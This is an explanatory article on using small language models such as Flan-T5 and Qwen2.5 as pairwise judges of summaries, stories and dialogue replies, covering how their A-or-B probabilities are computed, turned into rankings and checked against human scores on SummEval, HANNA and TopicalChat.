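# Small Language Models as Pairwise Judges of Generated Text, and How Their Comparisons Become Rankings

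## What a comparative judge does, and the models used for it

Comparative assessment uses a language model as a judge to rank texts. The judge receives two texts at a time, such as two summaries of the same news article, and is asked which is better. Its answers for many pairs are then combined to rank the whole set. Researchers use the method mostly to evaluate systems that generate text, such as summarisers, chatbots and story writers, and it works with judges small enough to run on a single graphics card. Much of the work on small judges comes from Mark Gales's group in the University of Cambridge's engineering department, so the evidence is less varied than the number of papers might suggest.

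Generated text is hard to mark because there is no single right answer. One article can have many good summaries, which may share few words. Human raters can cope with that, and their marks remain the standard, but rating takes a lot of labour, time and money, as Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023) point out in *LLM Comparative Assessment*. Older automatic measures, such as ROUGE (for summaries) and METEOR (for translations), count the words and phrases that a text shares with a reference, which is an example answer written by a person. Somebody has to write a reference for every input, and a good summary in different words scores badly. BERTScore compares meanings numerically, which helps with the wording problem, but it still needs a reference. Some measures need no reference but suit only one task. QuestEval, for example, uses question answering to check whether a summary is consistent with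 its source, so it doesn't measure whether a story is engaging.

An instruction-tuned language model, one with extra training in following written requests, is much more flexible. The evaluator puts the text and a question into the prompt, and can test a different quality by changing "coherent" to "engaging" in the question. The judge needs no reference text or sample ratings.

A language model can judge text in two standard ways. In absolute scoring, it sees one text and marks it on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 10. In comparative assessment, it sees two texts and picks the better one, and a separate calculation turns the picks into a ranking. Absolute scoring needs only one call to the model per text, but Fathullah and Gales (2025), in *Generalised Probabilistic Modelling and Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Comparative LLM-as-a-judge*, describe the scores as unreliable and liable to vary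 a lot from one judge to another. Liusie, Manakul and Gales started from the intuition that people often find it easier to choose between two things than to mark each one separately, and this has mostly held for small language models too.

Comparison also gives something up. A ranking shows which of three summaries is best, and the best of three bad summaries still comes first.

### Thurstone's law and the marking of exams

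In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone set out a way, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting, children's drawings or English compositions. Thurstone supposed that the quality an observer perceives in a specimen varies around a typical value from one look to the next, and that the observer picks whichever specimen seems better at that moment. Repeated verdicts on the same pair will therefore differ often if the two specimens are close in quality and rarely if they are far apart. So the proportion of verdicts that favor one specimen can be used to estimate how far apart the two are.

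In the simplest version of the law, every specimen fluctuates by the same amount and independently of the others. The distance between two specimens is then

S_1 − S_2 = 1.4142 × x_12

where x_12 is the number of standard deviations that corresponds, on a normal curve, to the proportion of verdicts for specimen 1. The factor is the square root of 2, because the difference between two independent fluctuations spreads more widely than either one alone. Suppose 84 per cent of verdicts favour the first specimen. Then x_12 is about 1 and the specimens are about 1.4 units apart. At 50 per cent the distance is zero. Thurstone recommended this version only for coarse work, and also gave very lopsided proportions less weight, since a figure like 0.99 pins down a distance less reliably than 0.55 does.

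The unit of measurement is the spread of an observer's own impressions. Thurstone, in *The Measurement of Value*, later called it "frankly subjective" but noted that the method still allows formal consistency checks. For example, the distances from A to B and from B to C should add up to the distance from A to C. The same kind of check applies to a language model's verdicts, which are sometimes inconsistent.

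Examiners still work this way. In autumn 2020, an English exam board used comparisons to help set grade boundaries for a GCSE in English Language and for A Levels in English Literature and Psychology. *Is one comparative judgement exercise for one exam paper sufficient* (Benton, 2025) describes the procedure. For each paper, five or six examiners went through 350 to 500 pairs of scripts, with one script in each pair from the current exam and one from the year before, and decided which showed the better performance. The board used the comparisons to find which marks on the two years' papers represented equal performance, not to mark individual students.

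*Evaluating accuracy and bias of different comparative judgment equating methods* (2025), by researchers at Ofqual, England's exams regulator, reports 17 comparison exercises in mathematics and English writing. These were an unusually good test of how accurate human comparisons are, because the relative difficulty of the exam papers was already known from a large statistical analysis. The results were mostly close to the statistical ones, with some evidence that examiners favoured work on the easier paper. The test was undemanding, though, because the papers differed very little in difficulty.

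Language models have since been used as judges alongside human examiners. No More Marking, a company that sells comparative judgement to schools, reports in *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* that it first asked language models to mark single essays and saw baffling errors. The models agreed with teachers much better when the company switched to pairs. In *Solving marking at scale!* (2026), it reports using a blend of human and AI judgement on nearly half a million pieces of student writing. These figures deserve some caution because they come from a seller, and a team at the University of Cambridge (2026) concluded that AI alone is too shallow and inconsistent to grade undergraduate work.

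### From logits to a probability

Thurstone needed many judgments of the same pair to get a proportion. A language model gives a comparable number in one pass because it generates text by assigning a probability to each possible next token.

The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit makes a token more likely to come next. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1 by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total over the whole vocabulary.

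For a judge, only two tokens matter, the ones that stand for the answers "A" and "B". Fathullah and Gales take their logits, z_A and z_B, and apply softmax to those two alone:

p = e^(z_A) / (e^(z_A) + e^(z_B))

Dividing the numerator and denominator by e^(z_A) gives p = 1/(1 + e^−(z_A − z_B)). This is the logistic function, logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), evaluated at x = z_A − z_B. Its graph is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through 0.5 at x = 0. So the judge's probability depends only on the gap between the two logits. If z_A is 2.1 and z_B is 1.3, the gap is 0.8 and p is 0.69.

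The calculation leaves out the probability of every token other than A and B. Suppose softmax over the full vocabulary gives A a probability of 0.345 and B 0.155, with the remaining half going to other tokens. The two-way probability of A is still 0.69. The wording of the prompt therefore has to steer the model towards answering A or B.

When an evaluator can see only the model's written answers, Liusie, Manakul and Gales suggest asking the same question several times and counting the share of answers that pick A. With ordinary sampling, this share converges to the probability that the logits give directly. But ten samples require ten calls, and the resulting share can only be a multiple of 0.1.

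The count resembles Thurstone's proportion, but its variation has a different source. Thurstone's observer gave different answers because the specimen looked different on different days. A language model computes the same logits every time it gets the same prompt, and its answers vary because they are drawn at random from the resulting probabilities. A figure of 0.69 may not reflect a modest gap in quality, and the judge may not be right 69 per cent of the time when it gives that figure.

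### Flan-T5, Qwen2.5 and what counts as small

Much of the judging in this literature uses two families of models. One is Flan-T5, which Google released in 2022. It is the older T5 model trained further on a large collection of language tasks phrased as instructions. The Flan-T5 judges have 220 million, 770 million, 3 billion or 11 billion parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside the network. Flan-T5 is an encoder-decoder model, in which the encoder turns the whole prompt into an internal representation and the decoder writes the answer from it token by token.

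Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen2.5-Instruct in 2024, and Fathullah and Gales use it at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. It is a decoder-only model, like most current chatbots, so a single network reads the prompt and continues it. For judging, the choice of design mostly affects where the evaluator places the opening words of the answer. With either design, the evaluator reads the logits of A and B at the next token.

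Input length matters more in practice. A comparison prompt has to hold both texts and often the source article, and Flan-T5 accepts little text. Liusie, Manakul and Gales put its limit at about 1,000 tokens, while *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (Liusie, Fathullah and colleagues, 2024) gives 512. With either limit, Flan-T5 can compare little besides summaries of short news articles. The 2023 experiments on podcast transcripts, which average over 5,000 tokens, did not use Flan-T5, and neither did the 2024 experiments on HANNA, a collection of 1,056 machine-written stories. Fathullah and Gales ranked the HANNA stories with Qwen2.5.

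"Small" has no agreed definition for judge models. The 2023 paper calls its judges, which have up to 13 billion parameters, "moderate-sized" and contrasts them with models of 175 billion or more. *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses eight open models of roughly 3 to 9 billion. Nearly all small judges have between a few hundred million and 14 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, a 3-billion model needs about 6 gigabytes of memory and a 14-billion model about 28. Models can also be too small to judge well. In the 2023 experiments, the 220-million Flan-T5 produced rankings of summaries and dialogue replies with almost no relation to the human ones, but the 770-million version was of some use.

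Cost is the main reason to accept a small judge. Comparing every pair of N texts in both orders takes N(N − 1) calls to the judge, so doubling the number of texts roughly quadruples the number of calls. SummEval, the standard collection of summaries with human scores, has 16 summaries for each of 100 news articles, which means 240 calls per article and 24,000 for the collection. Human raters scored four qualities, so judging all of them takes 96,000 calls. Comparing all the HANNA stories this way takes 1,114,080 calls for a single quality. Liusie, Manakul and Gales expected models of over 100 billion parameters to judge better, but said they didn't try them because of the price of making that many calls to a paid service.

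The other reason is access to logits, which anyone can read in a downloaded open model but many paid services withhold. Qian and colleagues say their method is restricted to open models for this reason, and the 2024 paper states that its method is less effective when a service returns only the verdict.

### Three summaries from prompt to ranking

Suppose a judge compares N texts, two at a time. Let i and j be any two of the texts, and let M be the number of comparisons the judge makes. A complete set covers every pair in both orders, so M = N(N − 1). For three summaries of one article, M is 6.

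For each comparison the evaluator fills a template with the article, the two summaries and the question, then reads off the preference probability p_ij. This is the probability the judge gives to text i being better than text j when text i comes first in the prompt. With several judges, an index k says whose probability it is, as in p_ij^(k); with one judge the index drops out. Suppose the six calls give these figures:

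| Pair (i, j) | p_ij (i first) | p_ji (j first) | Two-order average for i |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 1, 3 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 2, 3 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

In the last row, the judge favours whichever of summaries 2 and 3 comes first. This is position bias, a tendency to favour one position in the prompt regardless of the text there. The usual correction is the two-order average, (p_ij + 1 − p_ji)/2. For summaries 2 and 3, it gives (0.75 + 0.45)/2 = 0.60, a weak preference for summary 2.

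The simplest way to score the summaries is to average each one's corrected probabilities against the other two. Summary 1 gets (0.70 + 0.80)/2 = 0.75, summary 2 gets (0.30 + 0.60)/2 = 0.45, and summary 3 gets (0.20 + 0.40)/2 = 0.30, so the ranking is 1, 2, 3. A more principled alternative is a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each text i a latent score s_i, an unobserved measure of its quality. The scores are chosen so that logistic(s_i − s_j) is as close as possible to the corrected probability that text i beats text j. Only differences between latent scores matter, so adding 5 to all of them would leave the predicted probabilities unchanged.

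The last step is to check the ranking against people. Say human raters gave the three summaries 4.3, 3.0 and 3.7 out of 5. Their ranking is 1, 3, 2, so the judge has swapped summaries 2 and 3, the pair it was least sure about. The Spearman correlation, which measures agreement between two rankings from −1 to 1, is 0.5 here, or 50 in these papers, which multiply it by 100. On SummEval, researchers calculate the correlation for each article and average the results. Fathullah and Gales report averages of 42.3 for the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 and 46.1 for Qwen2.5 at the same size, using the complete set of comparisons and no correction for order.

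## How rankings are checked against human scores

Researchers check judges against a few public datasets, most of which were built to test older automatic measures. Human raters scored each text on a fixed scale instead of choosing between pairs, so researchers turn the scores into a ranking before comparing it with the judge's.

### SummEval

In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) took 100 random articles from CNN/DailyMail, a standard collection of news stories, and gathered the summaries that 16 systems had written for each. Raters scored every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence (how well the sentences build into an organised whole), consistency (whether the article supports every statement in the summary), fluency (the quality of individual sentences) and relevance (whether the summary includes the important content and leaves out the rest).

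Five crowd workers and three experts marked each summary. The crowd workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online tasks, and the experts had all written about summarisation. The correlation between the two groups' average marks was close to zero. One summary, for example, contained the phrase "camera camera camera". The experts gave it 1.7 for fluency and 5.0 for consistency, while the crowd gave it 2.8 and 3.2. Crowd workers seem to have formed one general impression of a summary and let it influence all four marks. *HaRiM+* (2022) cites this mismatch as a reason to trust only the expert marks, as other work on SummEval does.

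The experts didn't agree very well at first either. Fabbri and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.49 for the crowd and 0.41 for the experts. The experts then reviewed marks that differed from another expert's by more than 2 points, this time seeing each other's marks, and alpha rose to 0.71. Some of that rise came from fixing mistakes, but some may have come from experts adjusting their marks to match each other's, so 0.71 probably overstates how well three independent experts would agree. *Rating Roulette* (2025) recalculated the experts' agreement for separate qualities and got 0.80 for consistency, 0.59 for fluency and 0.40 for relevance.

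### HANNA and TopicalChat

People wrote 96 of the 1,056 stories in HANNA and machines wrote the other 960, though all of them are usually described as machine-written. Chhun, Colombo and colleagues (2022) started with 96 prompts from WritingPrompts, a collection of one-sentence story ideas and the stories people wrote from them. For each prompt, they took one human story and one story from each of 10 systems. The abstract of their paper, *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics*, attributes all 1,056 stories to the systems, which is probably where the error began. Fathullah and Gales repeat it, as does *What Makes a Good Story and How Can We Measure It?* (2024), a survey of story evaluation.

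The stories have scores from 1 to 5 on six criteria: relevance to the prompt, coherence, empathy (how well the reader understood the characters' emotions), surprise at the ending, engagement and complexity. Three Mechanical Turk workers scored each story, with the human story for the same prompt shown alongside for calibration. Workers had to name the first character mentioned to show they had read the text, and Chhun and colleagues discarded scores given in under 30 seconds. Even so, three workers gave one human story 5, 2 and 4 for relevance.

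For conversation, papers on judge models use the TopicalChat ratings from *USR* (Mehri and Eskenazi, 2020), which cover 60 dialogues with six possible replies to each. One model generated four of the six replies under different settings, and people wrote the other two. Three dialogue researchers rated each reply.

### Calculating the correlation

Spearman correlation ignores the sizes of the scores and uses only their order. The evaluator ranks the N texts once by human mark and once by the judge's score, takes the difference d between each text's two ranks, and calculates

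Spearman = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (N(N² − 1))

Here is an example with five summaries:

| Summary | Human mark | Human rank | Judge's score | Judge's rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.7 | 1 | 0.70 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 4.0 | 2 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3.3 | 3 | 0.40 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 2.7 | 4 | 0.20 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 2.0 | 5 | 0.45 | 3 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 8, so the correlation is 1 − 48/120 = 0.6, or 60 when multiplied by 100, as in these papers. Summary E, which the judge put two places too high, contributes 4 of the 8. The formula holds only when no texts tie. When some do, each tied text gets the average of the ranks they occupy, and the evaluator calculates an ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two columns of ranks.

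Chance has a large effect when few texts are ranked. A judge that ordered 16 summaries at random would score zero on average, but its scores for single articles would have a standard deviation of 1/√15, or about 26 points. Averaging over 100 articles reduces the standard deviation to about 2.6 points. A SummEval average of 45 is therefore far above what chance would produce, although the score for any one article is weak evidence of how well the judge ranks.

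### Within articles, over one pool, and between systems

For SummEval and TopicalChat, evaluators calculate the correlation with human scores separately for each article or dialogue and average the results. This shows how well the judge ranks texts that answer the same input. For HANNA, they calculate a single correlation over all the stories. A third option is to average each system's scores over all the inputs and correlate those averages, which shows whether the judge's scores separate good systems from bad ones.

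The choice can completely change how a judge looks. Manakul and Gales (2022), in *Podcast Summary Assessment*, released human marks for summaries of 179 podcast episodes. Assessors from NIST, the US standards institute, had graded the summaries Excellent, Good, Fair or Bad, a scale that the *TREC 2020 Podcasts Track Overview* (2021) ties to how well a summary helps a listener decide whether to play the episode. In their 2023 experiments, Liusie and colleagues used 15 summaries per episode and two sizes of Llama2-chat, an open chat model from Meta:

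| Judge | Method | Between systems | Within episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-chat, 7 billion | Absolute scoring | 88.5 | 2.6 |
| Llama2-chat, 7 billion | Comparative assessment | 88.2 | 37.4 |
| Llama2-chat, 13 billion | Absolute scoring | 80.0 | 25.3 |
| Llama2-chat, 13 billion | Comparative assessment | 97.1 | 45.5 |

With absolute scoring, the smaller model ranked the systems very well but ranked the summaries of a given episode hardly better than at random. Averaging over 179 episodes shrinks random error by a factor of about 13 (the square root of 179), so a judge with only a slight tendency to give better systems higher marks can still rank the systems correctly, even if its mark for any single summary is nearly useless. Liusie and colleagues blame the coarseness of the marks. Switching to comparisons barely changed the smaller model's results between systems but greatly improved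 them within episodes, while the larger model improved on both. The between-system figures rest on only 15 systems, so the gap between 88.5 and 88.2 is not meaningful.

Older measures show the same pattern. Manakul and Gales found that ROUGE-L scored 90.5 between systems and 35.0 within episodes when it used the podcast creators' descriptions as references. Between-system figures are reasonable to rely on when choosing a summariser, but choosing the best of several summaries requires within-episode figures.

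*Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) ranked 32 automatic evaluators with 12 correlation measures to test how much the choice of measure matters. On SummEval, every change of measure altered the ranking, and changing how scores were grouped altered it most. Across six datasets, pooling all the texts gave the most stable rankings, and comparing system averages the least stable.

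However, a comparative judge's scores on SummEval can't be pooled across articles. The judge compares only summaries of the same article, and its latent scores have no fixed zero, so a score of 1.2 for a summary of one article can't be compared with a score of 1.2 for a summary of another. Manakul and Gales give the same warning about any method whose scores aren't on an absolute scale.

The HANNA comparisons avoid this by pairing stories across prompts, which takes many more calls. Ranking the 11 stories for each prompt separately would take 110 calls per prompt, or 10,560 in all, against 1,114,080 for the whole pool. More than 99 per cent of the pool's comparisons are between stories written to different prompts. Such comparisons are reasonable for a quality like coherence, but asking which of two stories is more relevant makes no sense when they had different prompts to follow.

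In their 2024 experiments, Liusie and colleagues tested coherence, complexity and surprise separately and treated the stories as having no shared context. Fathullah and Gales averaged all six human marks, including relevance, into one overall score, so the two papers' HANNA results aren't directly comparable. The papers also used different judges; the 2024 experiments used Llama2-chat and Mistral.

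### Ties, disagreement and age

SummEval's marks for consistency and fluency are bunched at the top of the scale, so many summaries of the same article tie. Most systems average above 4.8 for consistency, whereas the averages for coherence range from 2.28 to 4.18. One baseline, which copies the first three sentences of the article, averages 4.98 for consistency, so no more than about seven of its 300 expert marks can be below 5.

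Ties in the human scores limit how high even a faultless judge can score. Suppose the experts give four summaries a 5 and the fifth a 3. A judge correctly puts the fifth last, but its probabilities are almost never exactly equal, so it also puts the other four in some order. Its Spearman correlation is 0.71, even though it never contradicts the experts. If the experts give every summary the same score, the correlation can't be calculated. Gao and colleagues add that ties on a coarse scale may not be reliable, since two summaries with a 5 may still differ in quality.

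This probably explains why the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 had a slightly lower Spearman correlation for consistency than for coherence in the 2023 experiments by Liusie and colleagues, even though it picked the summary that humans marked higher 82.0 per cent of the time on consistency and only 68.6 per cent on coherence. Those percentages cover only pairs with different human marks.

Disagreement between raters also limits how well a judge can match human scores, and the limit is quite low on HANNA. Chhun and colleagues estimated the reliability of the average of three workers' marks, where 1 would mean no random error, as 0.56 for complexity, 0.48 for relevance, 0.46 for engagement, 0.34 for empathy, 0.29 for coherence and 0.28 for surprise. By a standard result in test theory, even a judge that exactly predicted the average mark of an unlimited panel of such workers could expect a correlation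 with the actual three workers' average of only about the square root of the reliability. With correlations multiplied by 100, that is roughly 75 for complexity and 54 for coherence. These limits are rough, since the confidence interval for the reliability of the coherence marks runs from 0.10 to 0.48. Still, a judge's score of 42 on coherence, about the best in the 2024 experiments, is better than it seems when compared with 100.

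The human-written texts, by contrast, can raise a judge's score. HANNA's human stories average 3.76 over the six criteria, against 2.73 for the best system, and Chhun and colleagues removed them as outliers before calculating any correlations. The judge papers report a pool of 1,056 stories, so they appear to include the human ones. If the raters had put every human story above every machine story, a judge that could only tell the two groups apart, and ordered the stories within each group at random, would score about 25 on average. The true figure must be lower because the groups overlap, but part of a judge's score on HANNA may come from recognizing human writing. The effect could be larger on TopicalChat, where two of the six replies are human and have much higher average ratings than the rest. A judge using the same shortcut there could score up to about 69.

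Correlation also has no obvious pass mark. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose comparing the judge with individual raters. Their test leaves out one rater at a time and checks whether the judge or the omitted rater comes closer to the remaining raters' scores. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the raters, after some allowance for its lower cost. The test needs at least three raters and 50 to 100 examples. On nine of ten datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt, although open models such as Mistral and Llama 3.1 did worse than the closed ones. This seems a fairer standard than perfect correlation when raters disagree, but their mistakes still affect the result.

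Both main datasets are also old enough to have ended up in training data. SummEval's texts and scores have been public since 2020 and HANNA's since 2022, while Qwen2.5 dates from 2024. A model would gain much from this only if it had memorised the scores of particular texts, which seems unlikely for a small model but is hard to rule out without knowing what it was trained on. Flan-T5 could also be biased towards the summaries written by T5, the model it was built from, which is one of the systems it judges. The experts rated T5's summaries among the best, so this bias would increase Flan-T5's agreement with them.

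Age may matter more for the texts the judges read. SummEval's systems date from 2017 to 2019, and HANNA's best machine-written stories came from GPT-2. Fabbri and colleagues built SummEval partly because earlier datasets had the same problem. Previous work had found that standard measures agreed with one another on the weaker summaries in those datasets but diverged on the better ones that newer systems wrote. A judge that can spot a repeated word or an incoherent plot may not be able to rank two competent texts from 2026. HANNA's criteria are less dated than its stories, and *Steering Readerly Dynamics* (2026) uses Claude Opus 5, a much larger commercial model, to score new stories on the same six criteria.

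## Writing the comparison prompt and reading a probability from it

A judge's preference probability depends on the prompt and on the point in the reply where the evaluator reads the logits. The published templates are only a few lines long, but small differences between them can change many verdicts.

### Templates for summaries and stories

Fathullah and Gales print their templates in full. For Flan-T5, the encoder's input contains the article under the label "Article:", then the two summaries under "Summary A:" and "Summary B:", and on the last line the question "Which Summary is more coherent, Summary A or Summary B?" The evaluator begins the decoder's answer with the word "Summary" and reads the logits of A and B for the next token.

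Qwen2.5 is a chat model, so its template for the HANNA stories is split into messages. The system message describes the model as an expert story assessor. The user message contains the two stories, labelled "Story A:" and "Story B:", then asks "Which story is better overall, Story A or B?" and ends with an instruction to answer only with Story A or Story B. The assistant message, where the reply goes, already contains "Story" and a space.

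The story template has no place for the writing prompt, so the judge can't assess a story's relevance to it, even though relevance counts towards the overall human score.

Starting the model's answer with "Summary" matters because the model can otherwise phrase the same verdict in many ways. Its reply might begin with "Summary A", "A", "The first one" or "Both are coherent, but". In "Summary A", the verdict is the second word, but the logits of A and B at the first word cover only replies that open with a bare letter, which could be a tiny share of the possible replies. After "Summary", nearly all the probability for the next token should go to A and B.

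Liusie and colleagues define the preference probability slightly differently, using the probabilities of the whole labels "Summary A" and "Summary B". A model's probability for a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated given the tokens before it. So

p = P(Summary) × P(A | Summary) / [P(Summary) × P(A | Summary) + P(Summary) × P(B | Summary)]

P(Summary) cancels, leaving the same ratio that starting the model's answer with "Summary" gives in one step. But if the model would have opened with "Summary" only 2 per cent of the time, the ratio describes only that 2 per cent of its replies.

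Other templates rely more on the model to answer in the requested format. For Llama2-chat, Liusie and colleagues ended the prompt with "Answer:". Qian and colleagues tell the judge to "Output the letter A or B directly" and end the prompt with "Your output:", without starting the answer.

### From two logits to one number

The preference probability p is logistic(z_A − z_B), so it depends only on the gap between the two logits. Logits of 12.1 and 11.3 give the same probability, 0.69, as logits of 2.1 and 1.3. The gap equals ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds, so each extra unit of gap multiplies the odds by about 2.72.

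| Gap (z_A − z_B) | Odds for A | p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 2.2 to 1 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 55 to 1 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 2,981 to 1 | 0.9997 |

Rounding can matter for close pairs. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that stores values between 16 and 32 in steps of 0.125. If the logits fall in that range, a probability near 0.5 can change only in steps of about 0.03, and some pairs will tie exactly. Computing the final layer in 32-bit numbers removes most of this rounding.

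### When only the written answers are visible

If a service hides the logits, the evaluator can ask the same question n times and use the share of A answers as the estimate. Its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true probability of A. If p is 0.69 and n is 10, the standard error is about 0.15, so A typically gets 5 to 8 of the ten answers. Most of the answers will be B about 6 per cent of the time, and they will split evenly another 11 per cent, so in about one case out of six, ten samples fail to show which text the judge is more likely to choose.

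Getting the standard error down to 0.05 takes 86 samples, and getting it down to 0.01 takes over 2,100. Even ten samples per comparison would increase the number of calls needed to judge all four qualities on SummEval from 96,000 to 960,000. Sampling also makes it harder to distinguish between confident verdicts. A judge with a 0.99 probability of choosing A will choose it in all ten samples about 90 per cent of the time, while a judge with a probability of 0.95 will do so 60 per cent of the time.

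The samples have to be drawn at a temperature of 1. Temperature divides the logits before softmax, so a temperature of 0.5 doubles the gap between them and turns a probability of 0.69 into 0.83. At a temperature of zero, the model always writes its most likely token, so the ten answers are normally identical.

Some paid services list the probabilities of only the most likely tokens. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, used the top 20 tokens from OpenAI's service. This limit was a problem when they asked GPT-4o for scores from 1 to 99 without any reasoning, because the scores in the top 20 covered only about 0.9 of the probability on average. A comparison needs just two tokens, and both will usually be in the top 20.

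### Probability that goes to neither letter

Because the formula ignores all tokens except A and B, it can give 0.69 even when 99 per cent of the probability is on words like "Both" and "Neither". A ratio based on the remaining one per cent is weak evidence of a preference, so the total probability of A and B is worth recording alongside it.

Wang, Zhang and Choi use a version of this check when the judge's reply has no fixed format. They use the last position in the reply where the possible verdicts together have more than half of the probability. If there is none, they count the comparison as a tie. For small local judges that answer without reasoning, they supply the start of the answer, as Fathullah and Gales do.

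Starting the judge's answer for it also prevents it from declaring a tie. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that Llama-3.1-8B, judging without reasoning, was less accurate when it had more verdicts to choose from. They gave it two verdicts, three (with a tie) or five (with "slightly" and "significantly" better), and tested it on RewardBench and MT-Bench, two collections of paired chatbot replies with known preferences. Its accuracy on RewardBench was 68.6 per cent with two options, 66.3 with three and 58.5 with five. On MT-Bench it was 76.5, 70.8 and 64.8.

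This supports the two-way question, but the test was biased towards it because every pair used to measure accuracy had a clear winner, so a tie could never be the right answer. In SummEval, by contrast, many pairs of summaries have equal human marks for consistency or fluency.

### The space before the letter

Most tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens, attach a space to the word after it. A letter at the start of a line and the same letter after a space are therefore different tokens with separate logits. In Llama 3.1, for example, "D" is token 35 and " D" is token 423.

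The started answer in the Qwen2.5 template ends with a space, so the evaluator should read the probability of the bare letter. Without that trailing space, the likely next token would be the letter with a space attached in front. An evaluator who reads the wrong pair of tokens still gets a plausible-looking probability, but it comes from two very unlikely continuations. Printing the ten most likely next tokens for a few prompts is an easy way to catch this mistake.

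How the space before the answer letter is tokenized can affect accuracy, even when the evaluator reads the right tokens. *Mind the Gap* (2025) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions that ended in "Answer:", once with the space as a separate token and once with it joined to the letter. Joining them raised every model's accuracy on MMLU, a large set of exam questions. Qwen2.5 at 7 billion parameters gained 1.6 points (from 69.4 to 71.0 per cent), and Llama 3.1 at 8 billion gained 2.5. The largest gain on any dataset was over 11 points, for the 72-billion Qwen2.5. Confidence usually matched accuracy better too, though not for the 7-billion Qwen2.5.

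So the trailing space in "Story " is probably not the best choice. It probably reduces a small Qwen2.5 judge's accuracy only modestly, but the effect on story rankings could differ because the tests used questions with right answers. Numeric labels avoid the issue in Llama 3.1, whose tokeniser always separates a digit from the space before it. Its accuracy with numbered options was 62.2 per cent either way, between its two results with letters.

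### When the first token disagrees with the written answer

A more serious problem is that the letter with the highest probability at the first token may not be the one the model goes on to choose. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often this happens. They asked six chat models multiple-choice questions, noted which option letter was most likely as the first token, and then let the model write its answer in full. On MMLU, with an instruction to give only a single letter, the two disagreed this often:

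| Model | Disagreement (%) | Accuracy, written answer (%) | Accuracy, first token (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-chat, 7 billion | 51.4 | 41.0 | 34.9 |
| Llama2-chat, 13 billion | 35.3 | 47.6 | 40.2 |
| Llama2-chat, 70 billion | 13.2 | 55.6 | 53.9 |
| Mistral 7B, version 0.1 | 15.1 | 52.0 | 51.2 |
| Mistral 7B, version 0.2 | 10.2 | 53.6 | 53.2 |

Llama2-chat tends to begin with a pleasantry such as "Sure", and sometimes refuses to answer. The smallest version refused every MMLU question in the "moral scenarios" subject. On survey questions about public issues, its most likely first token disagreed with its written answer as much as 66.2 per cent of the time. Stricter instructions reduced this disagreement for most models, but an example of the answer format often increased it. When the example ended in "Answer: C", the 70-billion-parameter model's most likely first token was C about 85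 per cent of the time, while its written answers were much more evenly spread.

*Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers are also more robust to changes in the prompt. The two methods were about equally robust when they gave the same answer, which happened with only one of the models tested, Mistral.

These results are relevant because Liusie and colleagues used the two smaller Llama2-chat models as judges. But Wang, Ma and colleagues controlled the answer through instructions alone. A model whose answer already begins with "Summary" can't open with "Sure" or a polite refusal, so starting the answer this way should remove much of the disagreement. Templates that rely on an instruction are more likely to have this problem. Qian and colleagues' wording is close to the single-letter instruction in the MMLU test, and one of their judges, Llama-3.2-3B, produced nearly random rankings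 for consistency and fluency. It may be a poor judge, but some of the failure could come from reading its probabilities at the wrong point.

An evaluator can check this by letting the judge answer freely on about a hundred pairs and comparing its written choices with the probabilities. Simple string matching can miss many of these choices. On the survey questions, it identified the chosen option in only 55 per cent of the replies that Wang, Ma and colleagues had labelled by hand. They had to train a classifier to reach 99 per cent.

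### Small changes in wording

In their 2023 experiments, Liusie and colleagues tried two templates that a person would probably treat as the same request. One gives the article without a label and asks "Which Summary is more consistent, Summary A or Summary B?" The other labels the article "Passage:" and adds "relative to the passage" to the question.

The 7-billion-parameter Llama2-chat made very different choices with the two prompt templates. On SummEval's consistency comparisons, it chose the first summary 17 per cent of the time with the shorter template and 56 per cent with the longer one, so at least 39 per cent of its verdicts changed. The 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 was much steadier, choosing the first summary 46 and 47 per cent of the time. Liusie and colleagues average correlations with human scores over the two templates, so their main results don't show how much the rankings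 changed between templates.

Two later papers used the same judges with different prompts. On SummEval, Fathullah and Gales report an average Spearman correlation of 47.1 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and 46.1 for the 3-billion, while Qian and colleagues report 42.4 and 44.4. Both papers used every comparison and fitted the same type of Bradley-Terry model to the probabilities. Qian and colleagues also corrected for order, which usually helps, but still got lower figures. The prompt is the most obvious remaining difference, though the papers may differ in other details. Fathullah and Gales print their Qwen2.5 template only for stories.

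None of the summary templates defines the quality the judge is asked to compare. SummEval's raters had a definition of coherence, but the prompt gives the judge only the word "coherent". Qian and colleagues do add a definition to the prompt for dialogue replies.

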